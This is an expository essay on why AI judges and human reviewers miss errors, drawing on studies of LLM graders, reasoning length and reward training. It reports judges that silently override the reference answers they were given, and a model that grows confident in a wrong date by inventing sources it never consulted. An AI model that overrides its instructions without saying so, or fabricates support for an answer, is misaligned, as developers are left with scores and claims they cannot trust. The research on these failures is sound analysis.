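(The detailed figures for the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B imply an accuracy of 84.5%, slightly below the published total.)

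Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too heavily on parametric knowledge, which is what a model stored in its weights during training, but the last two columns suggest a more complicated explanation. A judge that ignored the reference would accept the true answer, but GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen models rejected it more than four times out of five. They behaved as if an answer had to be true and also match the reference, which is impossible when the reference is false. The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B erred in the opposite direction and accepted most answers of either kind, as if being true or matching the reference were enough. Its accuracy was only 3.6 points higher than the ordinary version's, but its errors were almost entirely different.

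The strength of a judge's belief seems to matter, as it does in Reason's account. On FreshQA, a set of questions labeled by how quickly their answers go out of date, false references harmed judging less when the facts change often, probably because models hold such facts less firmly. They harmed it more when the false answer named a famous person rather than an obscure one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges had stronger associations with famous names, which made the conflict with the question more obvious.

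A judge that rejects Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy may not have made an error. Real reference answers are sometimes wrong, and a developer might be glad of a judge that flags them. But the developer may also have information that the judge lacks, such as the result of an election held after the judge's training ended. A judge that overrides the reference without reporting it is unhelpful in both cases, because its score doesn't show which standard it used.

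### A slip of habit or a rule-based mistake

A judge that overrides the reference could be making a slip. Judges usually have to decide whether an answer is true. Grading against a false reference changes that routine, and slips are more likely when a routine changes, as with the bus driver in Wales. On this view, the judge intended to follow the reference but graded on truth out of habit.

The evidence favors a rule-based mistake, at least for GPT-4o. On SciQ, the gap between the judge's accuracy with the original references and with random false ones was 66.2 points with one run. Running the judge several times with step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote reduced the gap only to 65.4. Explicitly telling the judge to base its verdict only on the reference should correct most slips of habit, but it reduced the gap only from 48.7 points to 34.1.

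Changing the feature that triggers the rule did remove the error. Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its own wrong answer as the reference. The reference was still false, but on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gap fell almost to zero. The judges could evidently follow the grading procedure and failed only when the reference conflicted with their own answers.

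GPT-4o's reasoning texts are also consistent with a mistake in the plan. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which the judge was right without step-by-step reasoning and wrong with it. In all 50, the judge openly overrode the reference. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate answer repeated the error and that the right answer was Shere Khan, so it marked the candidate incorrect. These cases show a judge applying a standard deliberately, which is hard to describe as a slip. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose them for having a worse verdict with reasoning.

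The distinction is harder to draw for judges that give only a verdict. The ordinary Qwen-3-30B accepted 14.7% of the answers that matched the false reference, while its thinking version accepted 94.4%. The ordinary version may have followed a habit that a brief check would have stopped, or it may have applied a wrong rule that longer reasoning replaced with a better one.

### Trained reasoning and prompted reasoning

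The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B did far better than the ordinary one, but asking GPT-4o to reason step by step had mixed results. It narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on all four data sets. For random swaps, it narrowed the gap on PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, from 27.1 points to 15.7, but widened it on the other three data sets, including from 48.7 points to 66.2 on SciQ.

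One possible explanation is that a prompt gets an ordinary model to write reasons but doesn't teach it to question them. Given an absurd reference such as Bing Russell, the model writes that the reference is obviously wrong, then grades the answer on that basis without returning to its instructions. Tsui's experiments with planted errors also suggest this explanation, since ordinary models often left errors in their own text uncorrected, while reasoning models usually went back and fixed them. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which favors reasoning that catches early mistakes.

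Training doesn't guarantee this, as the thinking version of Qwen-3-4B shows. The comparison is also indirect, because Lee and colleagues tried the step-by-step prompt only on GPT-4o, and the two versions of Qwen-3-30B are separately released models that may differ in more than whether they reason. Giving the same prompt to the ordinary Qwen model would separate the effect of training from the effect of writing out reasons. GPT-5, no longer a new model, lost only 2.3 points on SciQ, so current judges may rarely fail this test.

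### When longer reasoning follows the familiar pattern

A judge that can solve a problem may still grade it incorrectly. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) reported that GPT-4 misgraded mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the solutions it was grading misled it. Accepting a solution because each line follows from the last is a good rule, but it fails when the first line is wrong, and a grader that reasons at length can still follow the same flawed path.

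In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. For one task, they wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One such puzzle is the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people has a better than even chance of including two who share a birthday. Their version mentions a room of people and the chance of a shared birthday, then asks how many rooms there are, to which the answer is one.

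Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as their reasoning budgets grew. The models typically began by noting that the question resembled a well-known paradox, then applied the paradox's complicated solution. The resemblance was a sign for the wrong rule. The models also read the final question, which was a countersign showing that the rule did not apply, but they did not act on it.

Gema and colleagues then added irrelevant mathematical puzzles to the same questions. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, accuracy tended to rise, most clearly for OpenAI's o3, even though the additions should have made the questions harder. They probably made the famous puzzle harder to recognize, so the models were less likely to apply its solution. If the models had been unable to count rooms, hiding the famous puzzle would not have helped.

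Longer reasoning can also displace a good rule. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well, and its predictions became less accurate. When given 8 or 16 examples of real students and their grades, it kept relying on study hours at every reasoning budget.

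Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. The models date from 2025, and none of them was grading. But graders also meet familiar-looking problems with an unfamiliar twist, such as the physics problem.

### What the category predicts

When a wrong verdict comes from a strong-but-wrong rule, deliberation should correct the verdict if it brings out a countersign and the evaluator acts on that countersign. Otherwise, deliberation will mostly supply reasons for the first verdict. The physics grader will correct its verdict if its reasoning focuses on the word "rolls", but spending the same number of tokens confirming that √35 is 5.9 will only make the wrong verdict seem better supported.

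The evidence on authority fits this prediction, because the reasoning model resisted the false expert best where it could calculate the answer itself. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits it too. They gave models either a general instruction to check themselves for bias or a specific warning that, among other things, popular opinion can mislead. On chemistry questions with a claimed majority opinion, the general instruction raised average accuracy by 8 points, while the specific warning lowered it by 2. On a set of preference questions, the specific warning raised accuracy by 19 points, the general instruction by 10, and five worked examples of unbiased judging by 27. The general instruction was enough to help when the models could check the facts, but when they couldn't, they did better if they were told which cue to distrust.

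In the grade-prediction task, the models began with a good rule and reasoned their way to a worse one, which counts against the simple form of the prediction. Deliberation can therefore lead a model to make rule-based mistakes, as well as to correct or defend them. Measuring its effect requires both a recovery rate (the share of wrong verdicts that added deliberation corrects) and a harm rate (the share of right verdicts that it makes wrong).

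A direct test would use pairs of grading problems in which the evaluator is likely to misapply the same rule, but the countersign is easier to see in one than in the other. One version of the physics problem could mention only that the ball rolls, while the other adds that it is spinning quickly when it reaches the bottom, with enough information in both to solve the problem. If the evaluator's error comes from a misapplied rule, extra deliberation should correct more wrong verdicts in the version that mentions the spin. If the recovery rate is the same in both, the error probably has another cause.

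## Knowledge-based mistakes: limits of reasoning and limits of knowledge

Rasmussen uses "knowledge-based" to describe reasoning from a mental model when no rule fits, though the name "knowledge-based mistake" is easy to misread as an error caused by not knowing something. Reasoning from a mental model succeeds if the model is accurate and the reasoning is sound.

Knowledge-based mistakes can come from faulty reasoning or faulty knowledge. Rasmussen observed that people seldom stop partway through a line of reasoning to go back and try another path, so they can reason badly even when their mental model is accurate. Sound reasoning can also lead to a mistake if the mental model is incomplete or wrong. Lecture notes by Johnson attribute knowledge-based errors both to incomplete or incorrect knowledge and to workload and outside constraints.

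It helps to split AI evaluators' knowledge-based mistakes into two kinds, because they call for different remedies. An evaluator could avoid a reasoning-bound error by reasoning better from what it already has, including its training and the prompt. A knowledge-bound error comes from a fact that the evaluator neither has nor can infer. More deliberation might correct a reasoning-bound error, but it should correct a knowledge-bound one only by luck. Failure to recall a stored fact counts as reasoning-bound, since thinking can bring the fact back.

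The physics grader that had learned about rotational energy but failed to recognize that it applied made a reasoning-bound error. The error of the version that had not learned about it is harder to classify, because that grader could in principle derive the missing term by adding up ½mv² over every particle of the spinning ball. Whether an error is knowledge-bound therefore depends on how much the evaluator can derive within its token budget, which can be a great deal in mathematics and physics.

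Knowledge-bound errors can also fall outside Reason's category of knowledge-based mistakes. The junior doctor who did not adjust the antibiotic dose saw no problem to reason about, and more time at the bedside would not have supplied the missing fact. An evaluator can fail in the same way if it runs a familiar check with no sign that it lacks a fact.

### A proof, a date and an unfamiliar field

A student might claim to have proved that a sequence converges because the gap between successive terms shrinks to zero. Shrinking gaps do not guarantee convergence. The gaps between the sums 1, 1 + ½, 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on shrink to zero, yet the sums grow without limit, because ⅓ and ¼ add up to more than ½, as do the next four fractions, the eight after that, and so on. A grader that can add fractions and understands convergence knows enough to find this counterexample. If it accepts the proof, its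 error is reasoning-bound, and longer deliberation can help if the grader tests the doubtful step instead of rereading it.

When a grader checks an obscure date, it is limited by its knowledge rather than its reasoning. One question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for artificial intelligence research. The answer is 1993. If a student answers 2005, nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong. The grader can use general knowledge to reject an absurd year, but it has to know the date to choose between 1993 and 2005.

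Mistakes are harder to classify when the evaluator lacks the field's concepts. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. Someone leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out how the lease affects the accounts for 2023. The standard allows a simplified treatment for low-value items, which spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years. The lease covers nine months of 2023, so the accounts show an expense of $7,875, of which $4,875 is not yet paid.

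If a grader understands accounting but lacks information about the exemption, one sentence in the prompt would supply it. That sentence may not help a grader that doesn't understand why an expense can differ from a payment, and such a grader can't identify what information it needs. It can still check the arithmetic, so it may pass any solution that adds up. To fill the gap by deliberating longer, it would have to work out part of accounting from scratch, and the rules of a standard are human conventions that nobody can derive by reasoning alone.

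Evidence from specialist fields seldom separates limits of knowledge from limits of reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When a language model graded the models' exam work, its grades differed substantially from those of human examiners. Missing legal knowledge, poor legal reasoning or a different marking standard would each explain the difference in grades.

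### Longer thinking on questions of fact

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps with questions like the one about Mylopoulos. Fourteen reasoning models answered three sets of questions without search or other tools: SimpleQA; FACTS Parametric, which covers topics that many people look up; and FRAMES, whose questions often require several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year that Picasso died.

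The researchers lengthened the reasoning by raising a model's effort setting, giving it a larger token budget, or adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

More reasoning hardly changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three sets. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort and nothing more from high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved more, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut off their reasoning.

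Wrong answers often became more common when models reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, their share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The increase came largely from questions the models had previously declined to answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on SimpleQA, 95.0% were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, but only because it declined more questions. Of the SimpleQA questions it stopped answering wrongly, it declined 93.1%.

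Many graders must give a verdict, so they can't make more errors by abstaining less. But some developers might let a judge answer "unsure" and send those cases to a person. If judges behave like these models, those that reason longer will send fewer cases to people, but their extra verdicts won't be reliable. Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt that did not invite models to abstain, which is closer to ordinary grading. Longer reasoning still did not consistently improve accuracy.

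Turning reasoning on made a much bigger difference than extending it. These are results on SimpleQA, with the shortest reasoning setting in the "on" columns:

| Model | Right, reasoning off | Right, reasoning on | Wrong, reasoning off | Wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
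| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning on average, which fits the evidence that models recover stored facts by reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B declined more questions but got no more right, possibly because it had few stored facts to recover. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later models will have stored more facts.

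### How a guess gathers support

To see why gpt-oss-20b answered more often at high effort, Zhao and colleagues read its reasoning. At low effort, the reasoning listed several years between 2009 and 2014 for the Mylopoulos award, and the model abstained. At high effort, the reasoning started with 2008 and 2004, moved to 2005, and then cited support for that year, including entries on Mylopoulos's CV and AAAI's website, neither of which the model could look up. The reasoning ended with the model "fairly sure" of 2005.

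Early in the same text, the model had written that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001, which can't be true if Mylopoulos became one in 1993. As long as the model assumed the 2001 date, it could not reach the right answer however long it searched.

Another of their examples partly reflects a limit of reasoning. The question asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. The model assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024, chose a game from 2014 and named the wrong villain. At one point it noted that *Borderlands 2* came out in 2012, ten years before 2022. Following this up would have led to the right answer, Handsome Jack, but the model went back to assuming a 2024 release.

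Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias in these texts, much like the human tendency to favor evidence for a theory one already holds. They found that on SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The high-effort texts were more than eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer probably came later in absolute terms, but a larger share of the text followed it, which leaves more room for invented support. Researchers could test whether the early guess causes the later confidence by deleting the guess and letting the model continue.

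### Why processing cannot add a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also use information theory to explain why longer reasoning should eventually stop helping. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Imagine 32 worlds that differ only in the year when Mylopoulos received the award, and suppose that the training data never mention it. The same training would produce the same model in every world. Given the same question and random draws, the model would give the same year in every world and be right in only one. Longer reasoning wouldn't help, because the model would write the same longer text in all 32.

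The general argument also applies when the training data contains some trace of the fact. Here A is the correct answer, M is the trained model, T is all the text the model produces about the question, and R is its final answer.

1. The correct answer can influence the model only through training, so M may depend on A.
2. Each token in T depends on the model, the question, the earlier tokens and a random draw. Once M is fixed, A has no further influence on T.
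3. The final answer R depends only on the question and T, perhaps with some added randomness.

The influence therefore runs along a chain:

A → M → T → R

The mutual information I(A; R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about A. According to a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, information about A cannot increase along such a chain. For any given question:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

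The final answer therefore cannot contain more information about the truth than the trained model does. This limit also applies to majority voting, because extra runs only add text to T.

Another theorem, Fano's inequality, turns the limit into a minimum error rate. If m answers are equally likely and information is in bits, the probability of error is at least:

1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

With 32 possible years and no information, this gives an error rate of at least 80%. A blind guess would be wrong 97% of the time, so the bound is correct but loose.

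The theorem limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, but it doesn't predict how many the model will attempt. If a model can correctly answer at most 10% of a set of questions, it will get at least 20% of the set wrong if it attempts 30%, and at least 80% wrong if it attempts 90%. The evidence that longer reasoning often leads models to attempt more questions comes only from the experiments.

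The theorem also cannot show that the tested models had reached their limit. GPT-5 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so missing facts may not explain most of its wrong answers. But SimpleQA's facts may be more obscure, or a few hundred tokens of reasoning may recover nearly everything that reasoning can. Accuracy would level off in either case. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to test which SimpleQA facts each model had stored.

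### What changes when the model is grading

The limit is strictest for completely arbitrary facts, but few facts are completely arbitrary. A grader who doesn't know when Mylopoulos received a scientific fellowship can still reject 1955, because Mylopoulos was born in 1943. Zhao and colleagues account for some answers being likelier than others by using entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone consults the model. When a question combines facts with reasoning, as the lease question does, the limit applies only to the facts.

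The argument also assumes no outside source supplies information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions about hard-to-find information, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, while wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. A reference answer also gives a grader outside information, and the answer being graded can too.

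A candidate answer comes from a student whose training may have included the fact. If X is the candidate answer, the chain becomes:

A → (M, X) → T → R

When a grader lacks knowledge, it is limited to the information it has and the information in the answer. Suppose a student is right on 80% of questions about obscure dates. A grader that knows this record but none of the dates can mark every answer correct and be right 80% of the time. But it can't tell which answers are wrong, so its verdicts are useless for choosing between answers.

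The wording of an answer may carry a little more information. If a student usually writes "probably" when it is unsure, the grader can beat chance by trusting answers that leave the word out. Several answers to the same question also help, since a student that gives 1993 in seven runs out of ten has probably learned something about the date. The grader may even learn about the exemption for low-value leases from a student's explanation, although it can't be sure that the exemption is real. Once the grader has used the information in the answers, further deliberation can't provide more.

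Ignorance is also harder to detect in verdicts than in answers. A correct-or-incorrect verdict has two possible values, so m is 2 and log₂ m is 1. Fano's formula then gives a minimum error rate of zero or less, which rules nothing out. The data processing inequality still holds, but a grader with no relevant knowledge can be right half the time by guessing, whereas a model guessing among 32 years would usually be wrong, so its ignorance would soon show.

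### Judging questions that the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a judge's own ability matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these 40 questions, and the researchers found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Six models produced 1,200 answers to the 200 questions. Three people marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear verdict.

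Five of the models then acted as judges. They could reason before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five runs. In one test, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair, with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with one written by a person. The table shows agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance:

| Judge | Had the judge answered correctly? | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
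|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a human reference, every judge in the table did far worse on questions that it had got wrong itself. A correct reference restored most of the agreement, as the last column shows, which suggests that these questions were not simply harder to grade. GPT-4o did even worse on these questions when it wrote its own reference, because it then compared the answers with a wrong one.

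Judges need correct references, but a model can write them if people check them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall agreement with people was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that the researchers had edited to be wrong.

These results don't show how many of the errors came from limits of knowledge, because the human references contained the facts, the reasoning and the final answer, and so could correct almost any kind of mistake. A more informative test would give the judge only the relevant principle, such as the exemption for low-value leases. If this corrected the verdict, the judge probably lacked the principle or had failed to recall it. If only the full solution helped, its reasoning probably failed. The judges are old models, and current ones could answer many more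 of these questions, but developers also use current judges on harder questions.

### When verdicts train another model

A grader that lacks a fact will tend to repeat the same wrong verdict, and one that lacks knowledge of a whole field may give wrong verdicts throughout that field. These errors can affect another model when developers use the verdicts as its training reward. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in 814 training runs for *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. Their main student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 if the grader accepted an answer, 0 if it rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

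In one set of runs, a small judge, Qwen3.5-9B, graded with a threshold so strict that it accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, and the judge rejected 11 of the 12. After training, Yue and Vance tested Llama on new questions about former states, such as Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, and it refused to answer 98% of those it had got right before training. When they blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

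To find the cause, they compared this judge with other graders, including a more lenient one whose verdicts on the 12 right answers they set by hand:

| Grader | Former-state capitals that Llama knew and then refused |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 2% |
| Answer key with random rejections, as much abstention overall as with strict judges | 50% |
| Strict Qwen3.5-9B judge | 98% |
| Lenient grader, all 12 right answers accepted | 5% |
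| Lenient grader, all 12 right answers rejected | 90% |

Random errors did much less damage to this category than systematic rejection, although enough of them made the student give up half the capitals. At the lenient setting, where graders accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the student gave up 4% to 5% of the capitals with random rejections and 42% with the Qwen3.5-9B judge.

The reward explains much of the difference. If a grader accepts the 12 right answers and rejects the other five, answering questions about former states earns an average of 12/17, or 0.71, more than the 0.5 for abstaining. If it also rejects four of the right answers, the average falls to 8/17, or 0.47. In a test with a strict grader, rejecting four of the 12 raised Llama's refusals from 31% to 85%. Random rejections also make answering less rewarding, but they fall on all kinds of questions, so the student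 has less reason to single out one kind.

Isolated false acceptances did not spread to new questions either. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of its students' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is the chance rate. The students had memorized wrong answers that the grader accepted for individual training questions.

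The Qwen3.5-9B judge lacked confidence rather than knowledge. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but the strict threshold was 0.98. A judge that lacked the knowledge would be even less confident, so it would reject the same answers under the same threshold. The hand-set verdicts also show that the pattern of rejections is enough to cause the damage, whatever the reason for it. A judge that lacks knowledge should therefore have a similar effect if the gap covers a kind of question that the student can recognize. A gap limited to a single fact, such as when Mylopoulos became a fellow, should matter much less.

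A panel of judges did not solve the problem, because the judges doubted the same answers. The majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 right answers. The two students gave up 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

A grader with no knowledge of its own did much better. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, the grader treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, students trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points (on a 100-point scale) of those trained with the answer key. Llama refused to answer only 11% of questions about the former-state capitals it had known. Even training with graders that knew the answers corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions. How much a grader knows seems to matter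 less for training than whether its errors are concentrated on one kind of question.

These findings concern small models and short factual answers, and the effect may differ for essays or code. The judges also gave a yes or no without reasoning first. Reasoning might have resolved their uncertainty about capitals they had mostly learned, but a judge that had never learned the capitals would probably have kept rejecting them. Before training, a developer can have the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then count the rejections for each kind of question.

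## How the errors of expert and novice reviewers differ

Expertise ought to remove gaps in knowledge, leaving expert reviewers with mostly slips, lapses and errors from strong-but-wrong rules. Experience may even add errors of the last kind, because a rule becomes strong only by succeeding many times. Panko warns that Rasmussen's levels fit novices poorly, because novices have had little time to develop rules and may not understand the subject well enough to reason from a mental model.

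Researchers can test parts of this by giving people work with known faults and counting how many they find. But a fault and the failure to notice it can have different causes. A typing error in a spreadsheet is a slip, while a reviewer may miss it because they skipped the cell, misread it or didn't know what the figure should be.

### Knowledge that reviewers have but do not use

Plumb and colleagues (1994), in *Error-Correction in Text*, asked whether people leave errors in a text because they don't know how to correct them or because they know how but don't apply that knowledge. High school and college students worked on two texts with planted errors, under three conditions. Both groups left errors mainly because they didn't notice them. Plumb and colleagues suggest that the students may have had few strategies for finding errors, had little motivation, or misunderstood what the task required.

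Hacker and colleagues (1994), in *Text Revision*, measured detection and correction separately. In one session, people looked for spelling, grammar and meaning errors in a text. In another, they tried to correct the same errors in workbook-style exercises. Someone who missed an error in the text but corrected it in the exercise had the knowledge and did not use it, while someone who failed both times probably lacked the knowledge.

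People noticed errors of grammar and meaning only if they knew how to correct them, but that knowledge was not always enough. For spelling errors, knowing the right spelling may be enough, probably because a misspelled word looks wrong by itself, whereas readers may notice an error of meaning only when they compare sentences.

In a second experiment, readers who answered questions about the text found nearly twice as many meaning errors as readers who had no questions, but no more spelling or grammar errors. The benefit was similar whether the questions tested comprehension or concerned only surface features, so the questions probably changed how people read rather than what they knew. Many of the missed errors therefore resemble recall failures, which a cue can correct.

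Novices have gaps in their knowledge, but they also overlook things for the same reasons as everyone else. Plumb's students were not expert editors, yet most of their trouble came from not using what they knew.

### Accountants and spreadsheet experts

Checking a spreadsheet takes expertise in both the subject and the software. Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) tested both kinds in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*. They asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 business students to check six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. Panko explains that some were "domain errors", in formulas that required accounting knowledge, and others were "device errors", such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell.

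The errors were simple and conspicuous, but people found only about 55% of them. Accountants did better than the students on the accounting errors. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than spreadsheet novices but were no better at finding errors in formulas, where their skill should have helped most. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the shortest time.

The accounting result is what we would expect if reviewers were limited by their knowledge. A reviewer has to know an accounting rule to see that a formula breaks it. Noticing that a formula points to the wrong cell mostly takes careful looking, so a novice can do it and even an expert can fail to. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because practicing accountants and business students also differ in other ways, including how often they check figures at work.

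Reviewers also face a different mix of faults from the one that people produce while working, because the person who did the work has already corrected some of them. Panko describes a 1984 study by Allwood, who recorded students as they solved mathematical problems. The students made 327 errors:

| Type of error | Share of errors made | Students caught | Share of errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
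| Execution, such as a wrong calculation | About 60% | 83% | 29% |
| Choice of method or higher-level mathematics | About 25% | 48% for method, 25% for higher-level | 40% |
| Skipped step | 9% | None | 29% |

Execution errors, which are mostly slips, were the most common and the easiest for students to catch. Skipped steps were rare but made up nearly three in ten of the errors that remained, because students never noticed them unprompted. The missing spin term in the physics student's solution is a skipped step.

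### Missed nodules in chest x-rays

A count of missed errors does not reveal where a reviewer went wrong. Radiologists' eye movements reveal a little more. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest x-rays for nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of lung cancer. They divided the misses into three groups:

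- In a search error, the radiologist's eyes never settle on the nodule.
- In a recognition error, they settle on or near it for less than 600 milliseconds.
- In a decision error, they stay there for longer, but the radiologist does not report a nodule.

About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. In Reason's terms, a search error is something like a lapse, since part of the check never happens, and a recognition error resembles a slip of perception. A decision error looks more like a mistake, although the timing is not enough to tell whether the radiologist trusted a strong-but-wrong rule or did not know what a nodule of that kind looks like.

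In *Looking for cancer*, Donovan and Litchfield (2013) compared four groups of ten people. One group had no experience of medical images, one was first-year radiography students, one was third-year radiography students, and the expert group was eight consultant radiologists and two radiographers who report on images. Everyone searched the same 30 x-rays, which contained 28 nodules, so each group had 280 chances to miss one. A threshold of one second separated recognition errors from decision errors.

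| Group | Never looked at | Looked at for under a second | Looked at for longer | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 34 | 51 | 72 | 157 |
| First-year students | 18 | 40 | 44 | 102 |
| Third-year students | 13 | 23 | 42 | 78 |
| Experts | 13 | 37 | 27 | 77 |

The experts made about 62% fewer search errors and about 62% fewer decision errors than the untrained group, but only 27% fewer recognition errors. Recognition errors therefore made up 48% of the experts' misses, compared with 32% of the untrained group's. The untrained group gave as much attention to the center of the chest, where normal anatomy can look like a nodule, as to the lungs, while the experts gave the lungs three times as much attention as the center.

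Donovan and Litchfield concluded that the type of error did not change systematically with expertise. A comparison of only the experts and the untrained group would suggest that expertise improves where people look and how they judge what they see, but does less to reduce failures of perception (recognition errors). The third-year students do not fit this pattern, because recognition errors made up a smaller share of their misses (29%) than of the untrained group's. The experts also missed almost exactly as many nodules as the third-year students, who had only 28 weeks of clinical experience.

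The viewing-time cut-off used to classify misses may have created part of the difference. Experts looked at nodules for an average of 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.3 for third-year students. A person who looks more briefly at everything will have more misses classed as recognition errors, whatever the cause. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of research on multiple-target searches, makes the general point that some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others, so a single cut-off will misclassify some misses.

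The mix of errors that experts make also varies with the type of image, and no single pattern seems to hold across tasks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that researchers traditionally thought the three kinds of error were about equally common in images of bones, breasts and lungs. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in a virtual flight through the colon, most errors were recognition errors and almost none were search errors.

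Reviews of real cases give better evidence that trained radiologists seldom fail through ignorance. In 1992, Renfrew and coauthors classified 182 cases from problem-case conferences at an American teaching hospital. Missed abnormalities and faulty reasoning were the most common categories, and lack of knowledge was one of the smaller ones. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, which describes this work, estimates that 60–80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist failed to identify an abnormality that was visible in retrospect. That figure probably includes some decision errors, because a report that leaves out a nodule looks the same whether the radiologist never saw it or saw and dismissed it.

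Finding one abnormality can also make people more likely to overlook another. *From "satisfaction of search"* describes a study in which recognition errors were 20% more common in searches with several targets than in searches with one, and people had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. A reviewer who has found one serious flaw in a piece of work may likewise be more likely to miss others.

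### Flaws planted in research papers

Peer reviewers are experts by profession, but they miss most of the flaws that researchers plant in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a randomized trial with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They disguised three published reports of clinical trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. All the reviewers assessed the first paper. One group then attended a day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a control group received neither. The reviewers assessed the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

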